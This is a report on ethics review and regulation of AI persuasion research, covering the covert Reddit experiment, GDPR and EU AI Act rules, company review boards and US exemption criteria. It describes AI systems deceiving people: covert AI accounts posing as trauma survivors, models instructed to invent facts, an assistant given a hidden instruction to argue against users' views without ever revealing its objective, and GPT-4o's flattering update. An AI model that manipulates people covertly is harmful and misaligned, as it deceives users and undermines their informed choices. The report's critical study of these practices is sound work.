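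Another change loosened the requirements. In the earlier version, a researcher who answered "yes" to any of the main questions had to apply to the committee. In the 2026 version, the faculty only recommends applying. A researcher planning to put covert AI accounts in a forum would now have to think about the forum's rules, but could then decide not to show the plan to anyone.

The committee also asks for less scientific information than it needs. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) tells applicants to leave out detailed scientific descriptions and document only how they will treat participants. For studies that use deception, it quotes the Swiss Psychological Society's standard that the expected benefit must outweigh the deception and there must be no alternative method. A committee can't judge either condition without knowing quite a lot about the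 science.

Zurich chose these arrangements, and Swiss law allows universities to be stricter. The University of Lucerne's Ethics Board regulations cover all research on people by the university's members that falls outside the Human Research Act and involves personal data or psychological stress. The Reddit experiment used personal data to build profiles, so these regulations would have covered it if the researchers had worked at Lucerne.

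In Germany, ethics review of research outside medicine is also voluntary in principle, and committees have more specific guidance. *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI-Forschungsprojekten*, a guide from ZEVEDI, a German centre for responsible digitalisation, sets out 26 criteria for AI projects and explains for each when a committee should not give a positive opinion.

### When the researcher leaves

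The university mainly argues that the Reddit experiment was not its project. The lead researcher left in September 2024, five months after the team applied and about two months before the first comments. The university told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students were working on the project during the experiment. It concludes that the researchers are responsible.

This reasonably describes who employed whom, but it doesn't settle who should have overseen the project. The researchers still presented the faculty's approval number to the forum's moderators. The faculty committee accepts an application if at least one applicant belongs to the faculty, and its positive opinions last up to four years, but neither its rules of procedure nor its guide covers an applicant who leaves. The university also acted as though it had some authority over the project when it formally warned the principal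 investigator, although a warning from a former employer has little practical force.

The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university, the faculty or individual researchers had conducted the study, and that she had to find out before deciding whom to investigate. The headings in her annual report for 2025, on datenschutz.ch, do not mention the Reddit study.

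A research team can keep the credibility of a university's ethics approval after the university has stopped supervising the study. To prevent this, the university could state in its approval letter that the approval lapses when the responsible researcher leaves, unless a colleague takes over or the new employer's committee accepts the study. The letter could also forbid the researchers to cite the approval after it lapses.

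### What American and British rules would have required

The Common Rule, the American federal regulation, would have been much stricter, but it probably did not apply. It applies to research, even abroad, when a US federal agency is involved. A Swiss team working in Zurich would have to follow the rule if it had a US federal grant, but not merely because Reddit and many of its users are American.

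If the rule had applied, the researchers would have needed approval before starting. The committee could have refused, and university officials could not have overruled it. The team would also have needed approval before switching to personalised arguments, since researchers may change an approved plan without approval only to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. The study would not have qualified for the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, which requires people to agree beforehand. The committee would therefore have had to decide whether the study met the conditions for a waiver of consent.

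When the Common Rule covers research abroad, its requirements apply in addition to local law. The head of the funding agency may accept a foreign country's procedures in place of the Common Rule's, but only after finding that they protect participants at least as well. Zurich's voluntary review probably would not have met that standard.

Many American universities apply similar standards to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules. But in most of the United States, someone with private money and no university post could run an experiment like the one on Reddit without getting approval from an ethics committee.

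The United Kingdom is more like Switzerland. British law requires ethics review for clinical trials and some other research, such as intrusive studies of adults who cannot consent. No general statute requires it for experiments on healthy adults' opinions, but universities and funders do. The Economic and Social Research Council, the main public funder of British social science, requires ethics review of the research on people that it funds, and expects researchers working abroad to find out what local review they need. A British academic who ignored the university's committee would risk their job and future grants, but would probably not be breaking the law.

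The research rules in all three countries therefore leave much the same gap for researchers outside these institutions. Data protection law is more likely to apply to them, because it depends much less on who pays them.

### Profiling and data protection

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Reddit team's use of AI to guess users' traits from their posts counts as profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Although the posts were public, they are still personal data if the person who wrote them is identifiable. A pseudonym doesn't necessarily prevent this, since people often reveal enough over 100 posts to be identified.

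The GDPR can apply to researchers outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people in it. The Zurich researchers worked outside the EU, but some of the Reddit users they studied were very likely in it. The researchers could hardly have claimed to have no idea where users lived, because they used software to infer users' locations.

Researchers covered by the GDPR need a legal basis for using personal data. A public university can often rely on its task of doing research in the public interest. Private individuals would more likely have to show a legitimate interest that the subjects' rights do not outweigh. Political opinions and ethnic origin have extra protection, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection can extend to sensitive facts inferred from other data. To use such data, researchers normally need explicit consent or a specific exception. One exception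 covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It might apply to a user who writes "I'm a socialist" in a debating forum, but it is harder to apply when a model infers someone's ethnicity from scattered remarks. Another exception covers scientific research, but it has to rest on EU or member state law, and a team in Switzerland may struggle to identify a law that applies.

The GDPR also requires researchers who obtain data about people from another source to tell those people, usually within a month. Researchers may withhold this notice if giving it would seriously damage the research, but they must then protect people in other ways, for instance by publishing the information they would have given. This exception could justify not telling people during a covert experiment, but the justification is much weaker once the data have been collected.

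In Switzerland, the data protection law that applies depends on who runs the study. The University of Zurich is a cantonal body, so the canton's Information and Data Protection Act governs its use of personal data, according to the university's 2018 policy. Private individuals come under the federal data protection act, which a different authority enforces. This is why Blonski needed to know who had run the study. The canton has been working on a complete revision of its act, so a new team should check which version is in force.

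At Zurich, the ethics committee leaves data security to a separate university office. If the research team doesn't consult that office, the committee may approve an experiment that depends on profiling even though no one has decided whether the profiling is lawful. A committee can prevent this by asking for the data protection office's written answer before making its own decision.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

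Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned marketing or using AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Act can apply to a team outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI's output.

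The ban took effect about six weeks before the Reddit researchers contacted the moderators, so most of the experiment predated it. The ban might not have applied to the rest. The invented trauma survivors were deceptive, but a regulator would also have had to show that a changed opinion about, say, housing costs was a harmful decision. The ban would apply much more clearly to an experiment in which a chatbot deceived people into making bad investments with their savings.

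The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it is uncertain whether this covers a typical persuasion experiment. There is a good case for exempting a model that researchers have trained to persuade and use only in one study. The case is weaker for an ordinary commercial chatbot with a new system prompt because, according to the Act's preamble, other AI systems remain subject to the rules when researchers use them.

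A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but it excludes testing in real-world conditions. A company could rely on this exemption to test a persuasive assistant in a laboratory, but not on customers. Real-world tests of systems that the Act classes as high-risk have their own rules, which generally require participants' informed consent. These rules are relevant to election studies because the high-risk list includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. However, they are aimed at developers preparing a product, so it is unclear whether they apply to a university team that will switch its chatbot off after the study.

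The Act also requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, after the Reddit experiment. Researchers running a similar experiment with users in the EU would now have to explain either how they met the duty or why the research exemption applied. The high-risk rules had the same starting date for most systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for systems on the list that includes elections. A team planning a study of a particular election should check the consolidated text to see which rules apply when it seeks approval and which will apply when it collects data.

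### Studies with several approvals

Some of the largest persuasion experiments went through more than one review. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* lists approval from a departmental committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute and the committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The participants were all adults in the UK who were recruited through Prolific and gave informed consent. Two of the three reviewing bodies were therefore in the participants' own country, which is a good sign in a cross-border study.

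The research team also included people at the London School of Economics and Stanford University, but neither university is on the list of approvals. This is not necessarily a fault, because universities often accept another institution's review. Under American guidance, a university's committee also usually doesn't have to review a study if the university's researcher only analyses data without identifying details.

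Several committees can approve a study without any of them examining the difficult part, if each assumes that another has. In one condition of the *Levers* experiments, the researchers explicitly told the model to use fabricated information. This raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by about 2.5 percentage points and did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Any of the three committees might have questioned telling participants invented facts, but the list doesn't show which of them dealt with it. Committees that share a study should agree in writing on who reviews the script, who reviews the data handling and who must approve changes.

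To reduce duplicate reviews, the US Common Rule generally requires US institutions collaborating on research it covers to rely on a single committee for the part conducted in the United States. This requirement doesn't apply to the part conducted abroad, so the team still has to find out what local review it needs there.

### The election experiments

The question of local review is more pressing for the experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, because the same team tried to influence voters in three countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages before the vote with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual and to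 adapt its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. They ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs and around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. More than 6,000 people took part across the three countries, according to Polskie Radio.

These studies avoided the main fault of the Reddit experiment because, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The team also had members in each country. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* lists the University of Regina in Canada and Jagiellonian University in Poland alongside Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell.

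A local co-author makes local review easier to arrange but doesn't prove that it happened. Canada's national research policy requires universities that receive federal research funds to review their staff's research on people, wherever it takes place, though a university may arrange for another board to do it. If the Regina researcher's role counted as conducting the study, Regina had to make sure a suitable board reviewed it. Polish law requires committee review of medical experiments. For a political survey, the requirement normally comes from the university, the funder or the journal. Press coverage of the experiments doesn't establish whether a Canadian or Polish committee reviewed them. Readers can check by looking for a named committee in each country, since a general statement that the study had ethics approval could refer to one American university.

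Local reviewers can raise legal questions that an American committee might not know to ask. Canada restricts what foreigners may spend to promote a candidate during an election campaign, and Poland bans campaigning from the day before the vote until the polls close. A local lawyer would need to advise on whether either rule covers a randomised experiment with chatbots on both sides. Local reviewers are also better placed to notice when a chatbot gets their country's politics wrong. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because the models' knowledge is better on some subjects than others. Such a model can mislead voters shortly before they vote, even when the consent form is honest.

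### Ethics dumping

Ethics dumping means taking research that would be unacceptable at home to a place with weaker review or protection. The European Commission popularised the term for research that institutions in rich countries export to poorer ones. The Zurich checklist warns of a related practice, "parachute science", in which outsiders collect data from a community without involving it and then leave.

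Swiss rules guard against ethics dumping in health research. If a Zurich study falls under the Human Research Act because of its aim but takes place entirely abroad, the cantonal committee must review it unless the study gets a comparable review in the other country. The university's 2018 policy has no equivalent rule for other research. A Zurich psychologist running a persuasion experiment abroad has to find out whether the other country requires local review. If it doesn't, the faculty's voluntary review may be the only one available.

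Researchers therefore have an opportunity for ethics dumping, and online experiments make it easier because a team can change its legal position by changing its funder or employer, without moving any equipment. But there is no public evidence that the Reddit researchers did this. Their lead was already working in Zurich and took the plan to the committee there. The later departure helped the university disclaim the study, but it doesn't show that anyone left to avoid review. Stronger evidence would be a refusal from one committee followed by an application to a more lenient one, or an internal message showing that the team chose a country for its rules.

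The other studies give even less reason for suspicion. The *Levers* team had the interests of its British participants reviewed in Britain. The election researchers ran their experiment on Americans as well as Canadians and Poles, so they were not taking abroad an experiment they were unwilling to run at home. Google DeepMind's manipulation study comes closer to the usual pattern of a rich-country institution working in a poorer country because it included people in India, but it also included people in Britain and the United States.

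A committee can check for ethics dumping by asking whether any other committee has refused or criticised the study, and whether the researchers would run it unchanged on people in their own country. On Zurich's checklist, researchers state whether another committee has already received the study and give the reference number of its approval, but there is no space to report a refusal.

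## Research by companies and government laboratories

A company in the United States can often run an AI persuasion experiment without outside approval. The Common Rule applies mainly to research with federal involvement, and AI companies usually pay for these experiments themselves. Some companies have set up their own review committees anyway, and so has the British government laboratory behind some of the largest persuasion experiments. In these cases, participants' protection depends largely on who sits on the committee and what it can refuse to approve.

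### When an American company needs review

Federal support brings a study under the Common Rule, and that support is generally money or other material help, according to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that enforces the rule. A company that uses its own money to pay Americans to argue with its chatbot is therefore outside the rule, however manipulative the chatbot is. When officials revised the rule in 2017, they decided not to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

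An institution can also commit itself to the rule. Anyone doing non-exempt research on people with HHS money must sign a written promise to follow it, called a Federalwide Assurance. Until March 2026, American institutions could tick a box on the form to extend this promise to all their research, whoever paid for it, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could then investigate their privately funded experiments too. OHRP then removed the box. According to its *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, institutions may still apply the rule to all their research as internal policy, but OHRP will not oversee the research they add this way.

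This change matters most for partnerships between universities and AI companies. If a company pays a university to test a persuasive chatbot, the university's committee will probably still review the study, but participants who think the committee reviewed it poorly can no longer expect a federal office to investigate. The change may also weaken protection under state law. One commenter on the plan warned that removing the box would affect which research the rules cover in states such as Virginia, and OHRP acknowledged that some states might have this problem.

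### Product tests and research

Because the Common Rule covers only research that aims at general knowledge, it also leaves out tests that a company runs only for its own use. A company that gives half its users a friendlier chatbot to see whether more of them renew their subscriptions is running a product test. The same comparison is research if the company makes it to learn whether friendliness makes people easier to persuade and plans to publish the answer. Users have the same experience either way and usually can't tell which kind of test they are in. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* uses the broader term "learning activities" for all the ways companies study people, because only some of them meet the traditional definition of human subjects research.

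The legal distinction between research and product testing is a poor guide to how much a test might affect people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days. As part of normal product testing before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. A chatbot that agrees every day with whatever its users feel may influence them more than one that argues with them about rent control for ten minutes in a study. If a company sends only its publishable studies to an ethics committee, the committee will not review tests like OpenAI's.

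### Facebook's emotion experiment

The best-known dispute over a company's research on its users began in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook published a paper with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 690,000 people without telling them, as Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback* recounts. Software classified posts from users' friends as positive or negative by the words in them. It hid some of the positive posts from one group, some of the negative posts from another, and posts chosen at random from comparison groups. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own later posts to test whether emotions spread through the site.

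People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. People who saw fewer positive posts did the opposite. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly one word in every thousand written. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even a much smaller effect would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on a site of Facebook's size.

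The average effect was small, so serious harm to a typical user is unlikely. But the average is weak evidence about users who were already depressed, and the researchers didn't ask anyone how they felt.

"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Forbes later reported that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even when a website's terms mention research, people who agree to them learn almost nothing about a particular experiment.

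Cornell's committee decided that it did not have to review the study, because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. This fits HHS's test for whether an institution is "engaged" in research. In general, an institution is engaged if its employees get data by interacting with or intervening on people, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain people's consent. All three authors had helped design the experiment, but design is not on that list. If an academic today helped an AI company design a persuasion experiment and write up the results, the university might not have to review it as long as the company dealt with the participants and kept their identifiable data to itself.

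The journal PNAS required research on people to follow the Common Rule, even though the law did not require this of Facebook. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said in remarks that Retraction Watch reproduced that the authors had told her Cornell approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset". That kind of approval covers what researchers do with the data, but the objections to this study were about how Facebook had produced the data. Fiske believed that Facebook had also reviewed the study, "in some unspecified way".

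In July 2014, PNAS published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which warned readers about the Facebook emotion study without retracting it. The editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook was "under no obligation" to follow the Common Rule, as quoted in Live Science's *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study*. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

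The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked PNAS, OHRP and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the Facebook study. In The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), Grimmelmann explained that they wrote to several bodies because responsibility was spread across the journal, Cornell and Facebook. They also wrote to the attorney general of Maryland, where a 2002 law applies the federal standards to research on people regardless of funding. By then the dating site OkCupid had admitted lying to users about how compatible they were with potential dates, and the two professors accused OkCupid and Facebook of a "blatant violation" of the Maryland law, MediaPost reported. The attorney general said his office would review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. The state does not seem to have prosecuted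 or sued either company.

Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) objected that their reading would put companies at risk of breaking the law whenever they ran a basic experiment on a product. This worry is reasonable, but the federal definition of research addresses much of it, because a company comparing two versions of a checkout page for its own use is not trying to add to general knowledge. An AI company that publishes a paper on how chatbots change people's minds would find that much harder to claim, so it should get legal advice before recruiting people in Maryland.

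Facebook and Kramer both apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) write in *Unexpected expectations* that the apologies showed that the backlash had surprised the company, the researchers and the journal. In October 2014, Facebook announced clearer guidelines for its researchers, ethics training for new engineers, and a stricter review for studies of sensitive subjects such as emotions. A panel of senior employees from research, engineering, law, privacy and policy would do this review. Facebook did not promise to ask users for consent to particular experiments, or to give outsiders a vote.

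### Review inside the AI companies

Company committees that review research on people are older than the current AI industry. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists an ethics review programme at Microsoft Research from 2013 and a committee at DeepMind from 2019. It recommends that reviewers include scientific experts, community representatives and people who know research ethics.

Google DeepMind now gives the clearest public account of who reviews its manipulation research. The independently chaired Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee oversaw the study by Akbulut and colleagues and has also reviewed much smaller studies. It gave a "favorable opinion" to the pilot for *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), in which 30 DeepMind employees volunteered to test a way of adjusting a chatbot's content filter.

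The manipulation study that the committee reviewed involved deception. The researchers told people in the finance experiments that they were testing an investment platform and people in the health experiments that they were testing a health platform. They also invented the funds, the food supplements and the non-profit organisations that people in the policy experiments thought they could donate to. The researchers told participants the truth in a debriefing at the end.

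Akbulut and colleagues used fictional products and small bonuses because, citing the Belmont Report, they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment on AI manipulation. A private company was therefore applying principles that no federal rule required it to follow. But whatever participants agreed to at the start, they had not been told that the chatbot had a hidden goal.

DeepMind has said less about the review of a more recent study. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers wanted to see whether a chatbot that knew more about people would make them feel closer to it, rely on it more or tell it more. Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities, which the researchers presented as an eligibility check.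 For one of the three groups, an AI model turned the answers into a profile for the chatbot to use.

An "internal ethics board" approved this study, but the researchers do not name the board or say who chairs it. They debriefed all participants, including those who dropped out, told them which group they had been in, and offered to delete all their answers and messages. That offer was important because participants had given the researchers intimate information before they could know what it was for.

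OpenAI has tested persuasion in ways that raise fewer ethical problems. For the system card of its o1 model, a safety document published in December 2024, it used existing posts from r/ChangeMyView and the replies people had already written to them. Its models also wrote replies, and human evaluators rated how persuasive each reply was. The models did better than roughly 80 to 90% of the human replies. The test exposed no forum users to AI-written comments, but the evaluators were judging arguments addressed to someone else, and an argument they found persuasive may not change the mind of the person who holds the opinion.

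OpenAI has also tried to change people's minds directly. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes testing the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race was not expected to be close. The company surveyed them again a week later and then played them recordings that argued for the opposite side. These precautions were sensible, and the company had evidently considered the risk of influencing an election. The card does not name a committee that approved the test. By contrast, OpenAI reported approval from an institutional review board for a 2025 trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks so that researchers could study its emotional effects. Working with a university can subject a company to review that it would not otherwise need.

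Anthropic published its main persuasion experiment in April 2024. In it, 3,832 people rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument written by a person or an AI model, and rated the claim again. One version of the instructions allowed the model to invent facts and sources. An ethics committee should look closely at such an instruction, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly described which body reviews its experiments on people. Meta, which owns Facebook, has published accounts of the internal review process it set up after 2014, but it does not seem to have released a comparable AI persuasion experiment that would show how the process handles one.

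### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Gausen reports in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that nearly 100,000 people have taken part in studies by the institute's team of how AI influences people. The institute's Research Assurance Board reviews such experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and the study by Hackenburg and colleagues also had university approval.

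Other studies rely on the institute's board alone. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) names no other reviewer for two experiments, which had final samples of 8,000 and 9,950 people. All participants gave informed consent, and the researchers publicly registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. Still, a government body approved its own research on how to get people to act politically. There is no sign that the institute misused the work, but any government has an interest in what the public does politically, which is a good reason to have someone outside government review such research.

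The consent form for another of the institute's studies, *RealityTest* (2026), shows a more practical weakness. The study examines how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI and does not test persuasion. An internal committee of the department reviewed its ethics and data protection, including whether it needed a formal assessment of privacy risks. It is unclear whether this committee is the Research Assurance Board.

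Reviewing ethics and data protection together is better than Zurich's practice of reviewing them separately. The complaints procedure is much worse, because the form names the lead researcher as the contact for concerns and tells people who remain unhappy to send a formal complaint to the same researcher at the same email address. Participants in a study of manipulation need to be able to complain to someone who did not run it.

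### The case for and against internal review

An internal committee can read the chatbot's instructions, try the unreleased model and question the engineers who trained it, while an outside committee often has to rely on the researchers' summary. This access matters because problems may appear only in real conversations. Before the main personalisation study, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, read some of the conversations and found that the chatbot sometimes escalated their emotional content, so they changed its instructions for every group. A committee that understands the technology is more likely to insist on such a pilot and to know what to look for in the results.

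Internal review can also be faster. Companies want test results before they release a model, and a review that took two months, the maximum at Zurich, might finish after the release. A company facing that delay could skip the experiment and release the model without knowing how persuasive it is. A few thousand paid volunteers would avoid a small risk, but millions of customers would be using a model whose risk is unknown.

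Company ethics committees also have a conflict of interest. DeepMind used results from its manipulation study in the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, so if its committee had refused the study, the company would have had less evidence about its own product. Members who depend on the company for their jobs may find it hard to refuse such a study. Independent chairs help, but less so if the company appoints them, can overrule them or decides which studies they see.

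The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that ethics committees generally consist of members of the department or company whose proposals they evaluate. This problem is milder at universities. When an American university's committee reviews federally funded research, the Common Rule requires at least one member from outside the university, university officials cannot override a refusal, and the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can investigate. A company's committee has these safeguards only if the company adopts them.

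Outsiders can't tell how well the internal committees work. The published papers report that a committee approved the study, but not what changes it asked for. Neither DeepMind nor the UK AI Security Institute appears to publish how many studies its committee has refused, and none of the big AI companies seems to have explained which tests on ordinary users a committee must review. These organizations could release this information without revealing trade secrets or waiting for the independent consumer review boards that some scholars have proposed.

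Journals and university partners could require ethics review now as a condition of working with a company, but they cannot impose this condition on tests that a company runs alone and never publishes.

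## Deciding whether a study is exempt or needs full review

An American university committee that receives a plan for a persuasion experiment must first decide how closely to examine it. A member of staff may clear the plan in a few days, or the full committee may take months. The level of review also determines whether anyone has to judge the consent form, ask about debriefing or approve later changes. Yale and Columbia both chose exemption, the lightest level, for an experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against American voters' views over eight weeks. It is hard to see how that experiment qualified under the federal guidance on exemptions.

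### The decision in order

The committee's office works through these questions:

1. Is it research? An experiment that academics intend to publish will almost always pass this test.
2. Are there human subjects? People who talk to an experimental chatbot are subjects, even if the researchers leave out their names. In Columbia University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers who interview people anonymously learn that they must still submit their plans.
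3. Does the study fit an exempt category? Every part of it has to fit. At Columbia, one part that does not qualify makes the whole project ineligible.
4. Is expedited review open? The federal list of eligible research, which NUNM, a university of natural medicine in Oregon, reproduces, includes research on communication, cultural beliefs and social behaviour. A persuasion experiment will usually be on it, so the decision depends on whether the risk is more than minimal.
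5. If none of these routes is open, the full committee must meet.

To be exempt, a persuasion experiment generally has to qualify as a benign behavioural intervention, the third of the eight exempt categories. The category for surveys and interviews covers only studies that ask questions or observe people, and a chatbot that tries to change people's answers is an intervention. Most of the other categories, such as those for classroom teaching, taste tests and the reuse of existing data, have little to do with persuasion.

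The word "exempt" misleads many researchers. Concordia University Wisconsin's *Determination of human subjects risk and IRB review category* states that they must still submit exempt projects. At Columbia, the committee's staff usually decide whether a study is exempt, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* prohibits researchers from deciding this alone. Once a study is exempt, the committee has largely finished its oversight. In one exemption letter, Yale told researchers that their study needed no further oversight unless they changed it in a way that affected the exemption.

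An exempt study that collects sensitive, identifiable information gets a "limited review", in which the committee's chair or a designated reviewer checks only that the researchers will protect privacy and keep the data confidential. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the study's benefits justify its risks. According to Columbia, a study under expedited or full review has to meet seven criteria, including the one on privacy and confidentiality.

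### What counts as a benign behavioural intervention

The Common Rule dates from 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), but this category is much newer. Federal agencies created it in the revision they published in the Federal Register in January 2017. Columbia University's *The Revised Common Rule* reproduces the text of 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), which sets these conditions:

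- The subjects are adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of information.
- The researchers collect information only from what subjects say, write or enter, or from audio or video recordings.
- The study meets at least one of three privacy conditions. The researchers record the data so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, or disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose subjects to legal trouble or damage their finances, jobs, education or reputation, or the committee carries out a limited review.
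- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive.
- It is not likely to have a significant adverse lasting impact.
- The researchers have no reason to think subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- If the researchers deceive subjects about the nature or purposes of the research, the subjects must have agreed to this beforehand, after learning that they would be unaware of those things or misled about them.

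The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions, and deciding how to share a small sum of cash with someone else.

The regulation does not define "brief". The closest thing to an official definition is in a recommendation that HHS (2017) published from an advisory committee on research protections. The committee recommends that the intervention last from a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Researchers may collect data for longer, but if they can't easily separate the intervention from the data collection, the whole activity should be brief. The University of Oregon (2024) has adopted the limit of a few hours as a rule. The University of Pittsburgh notes in *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)* that "brief" has no specific length, but also asks that interventions last minutes or hours.

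Two of the advisory committee's examples help in judging persuasion experiments. In one, nursing home staff play music every night for two weeks to patients who have agreed to it, and measure their mood. The committee considered the music benign but not brief, so the study could not be exempt. In the other, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team always rejects them. The students have agreed not to be told some of the study's aims and methods, but the study still cannot be exempt, because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated by the rejection or by the explanation afterwards. Someone who enjoyed talking to a chatbot could likewise be upset to learn what its instructions were, and an ethics committee should take that into account.

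A typical survey experiment meets these conditions fairly easily. Participants know they are in a study, and they have a conversation of perhaps 15 minutes about a topic such as rent control. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology even treated the conspiracy experiments as exempt.

### The stealth chatbot experiment

Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI company could quietly use its assistant to change people's political opinions. They built an assistant with web search, voice conversation and most other features of a commercial one. In June and July 2026, they emailed about five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They asked people who already used AI to supply a "handoff document", in which their usual assistant passed on their preferences and instructions.

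Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the new assistant, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- A control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- A stealth group of 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The assistant was to argue against each person's existing view whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation.
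- The other 632 people kept the ordinary assistant, then had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

All three groups earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects amount to shifts in support of roughly 1 percentage point for the stealth persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect runs from almost zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate.

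The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. In September, they added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the assistant in all three groups, which helped raise the figure to 60% by the end. Even among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

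The main experiment followed a shorter one on the same people. For nine days in July, the assistant gave about half of them a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. When making the one-sided case, it was instructed not to volunteer any harms, to steer web searches towards favourable evidence, and never to reveal its objective. It was also instructed to stop advocating if a user seemed distressed.

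The researchers paid participants to discuss social media that week, which gave the assistant far more opportunity to persuade them. It moved their attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the overall effect was no longer statistically detectable. Two weeks before that survey, participants who had heard the one-sided case were still less likely than the others to think that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations.

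Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues gave informed consent before the initial survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to get started, and that it might involve "exposure to persuasive information". Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. The researchers give both protocol numbers in their supplement, but they don't name an exempt category or describe any debriefing there or in the main paper.

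### Testing the experiment against the conditions

The exemption letters would probably show which category the universities used, since Yale's letter for the other study cites the exact paragraph of the regulation. Without those letters, the natural step is to check whether the study fits the benign behavioural intervention category.

| Condition | What happened in the experiment | Did it meet the condition? |
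|---|---|---|
| Adults who agree beforehand | Registered voters consented to a study, but not to an assistant with a hidden goal | Partly |
| Information from answers, data entry or recordings | Surveys and conversations, plus handoff documents written by other AI systems | Probably |
| One of the privacy conditions | Researchers could link people to voter records and read their conversations | Probably only with a limited review |
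| Brief | The hidden instruction operated for eight weeks | No, on the federal advice |
| Harmless, painless and not invasive | Short arguments about economic policy | Probably |
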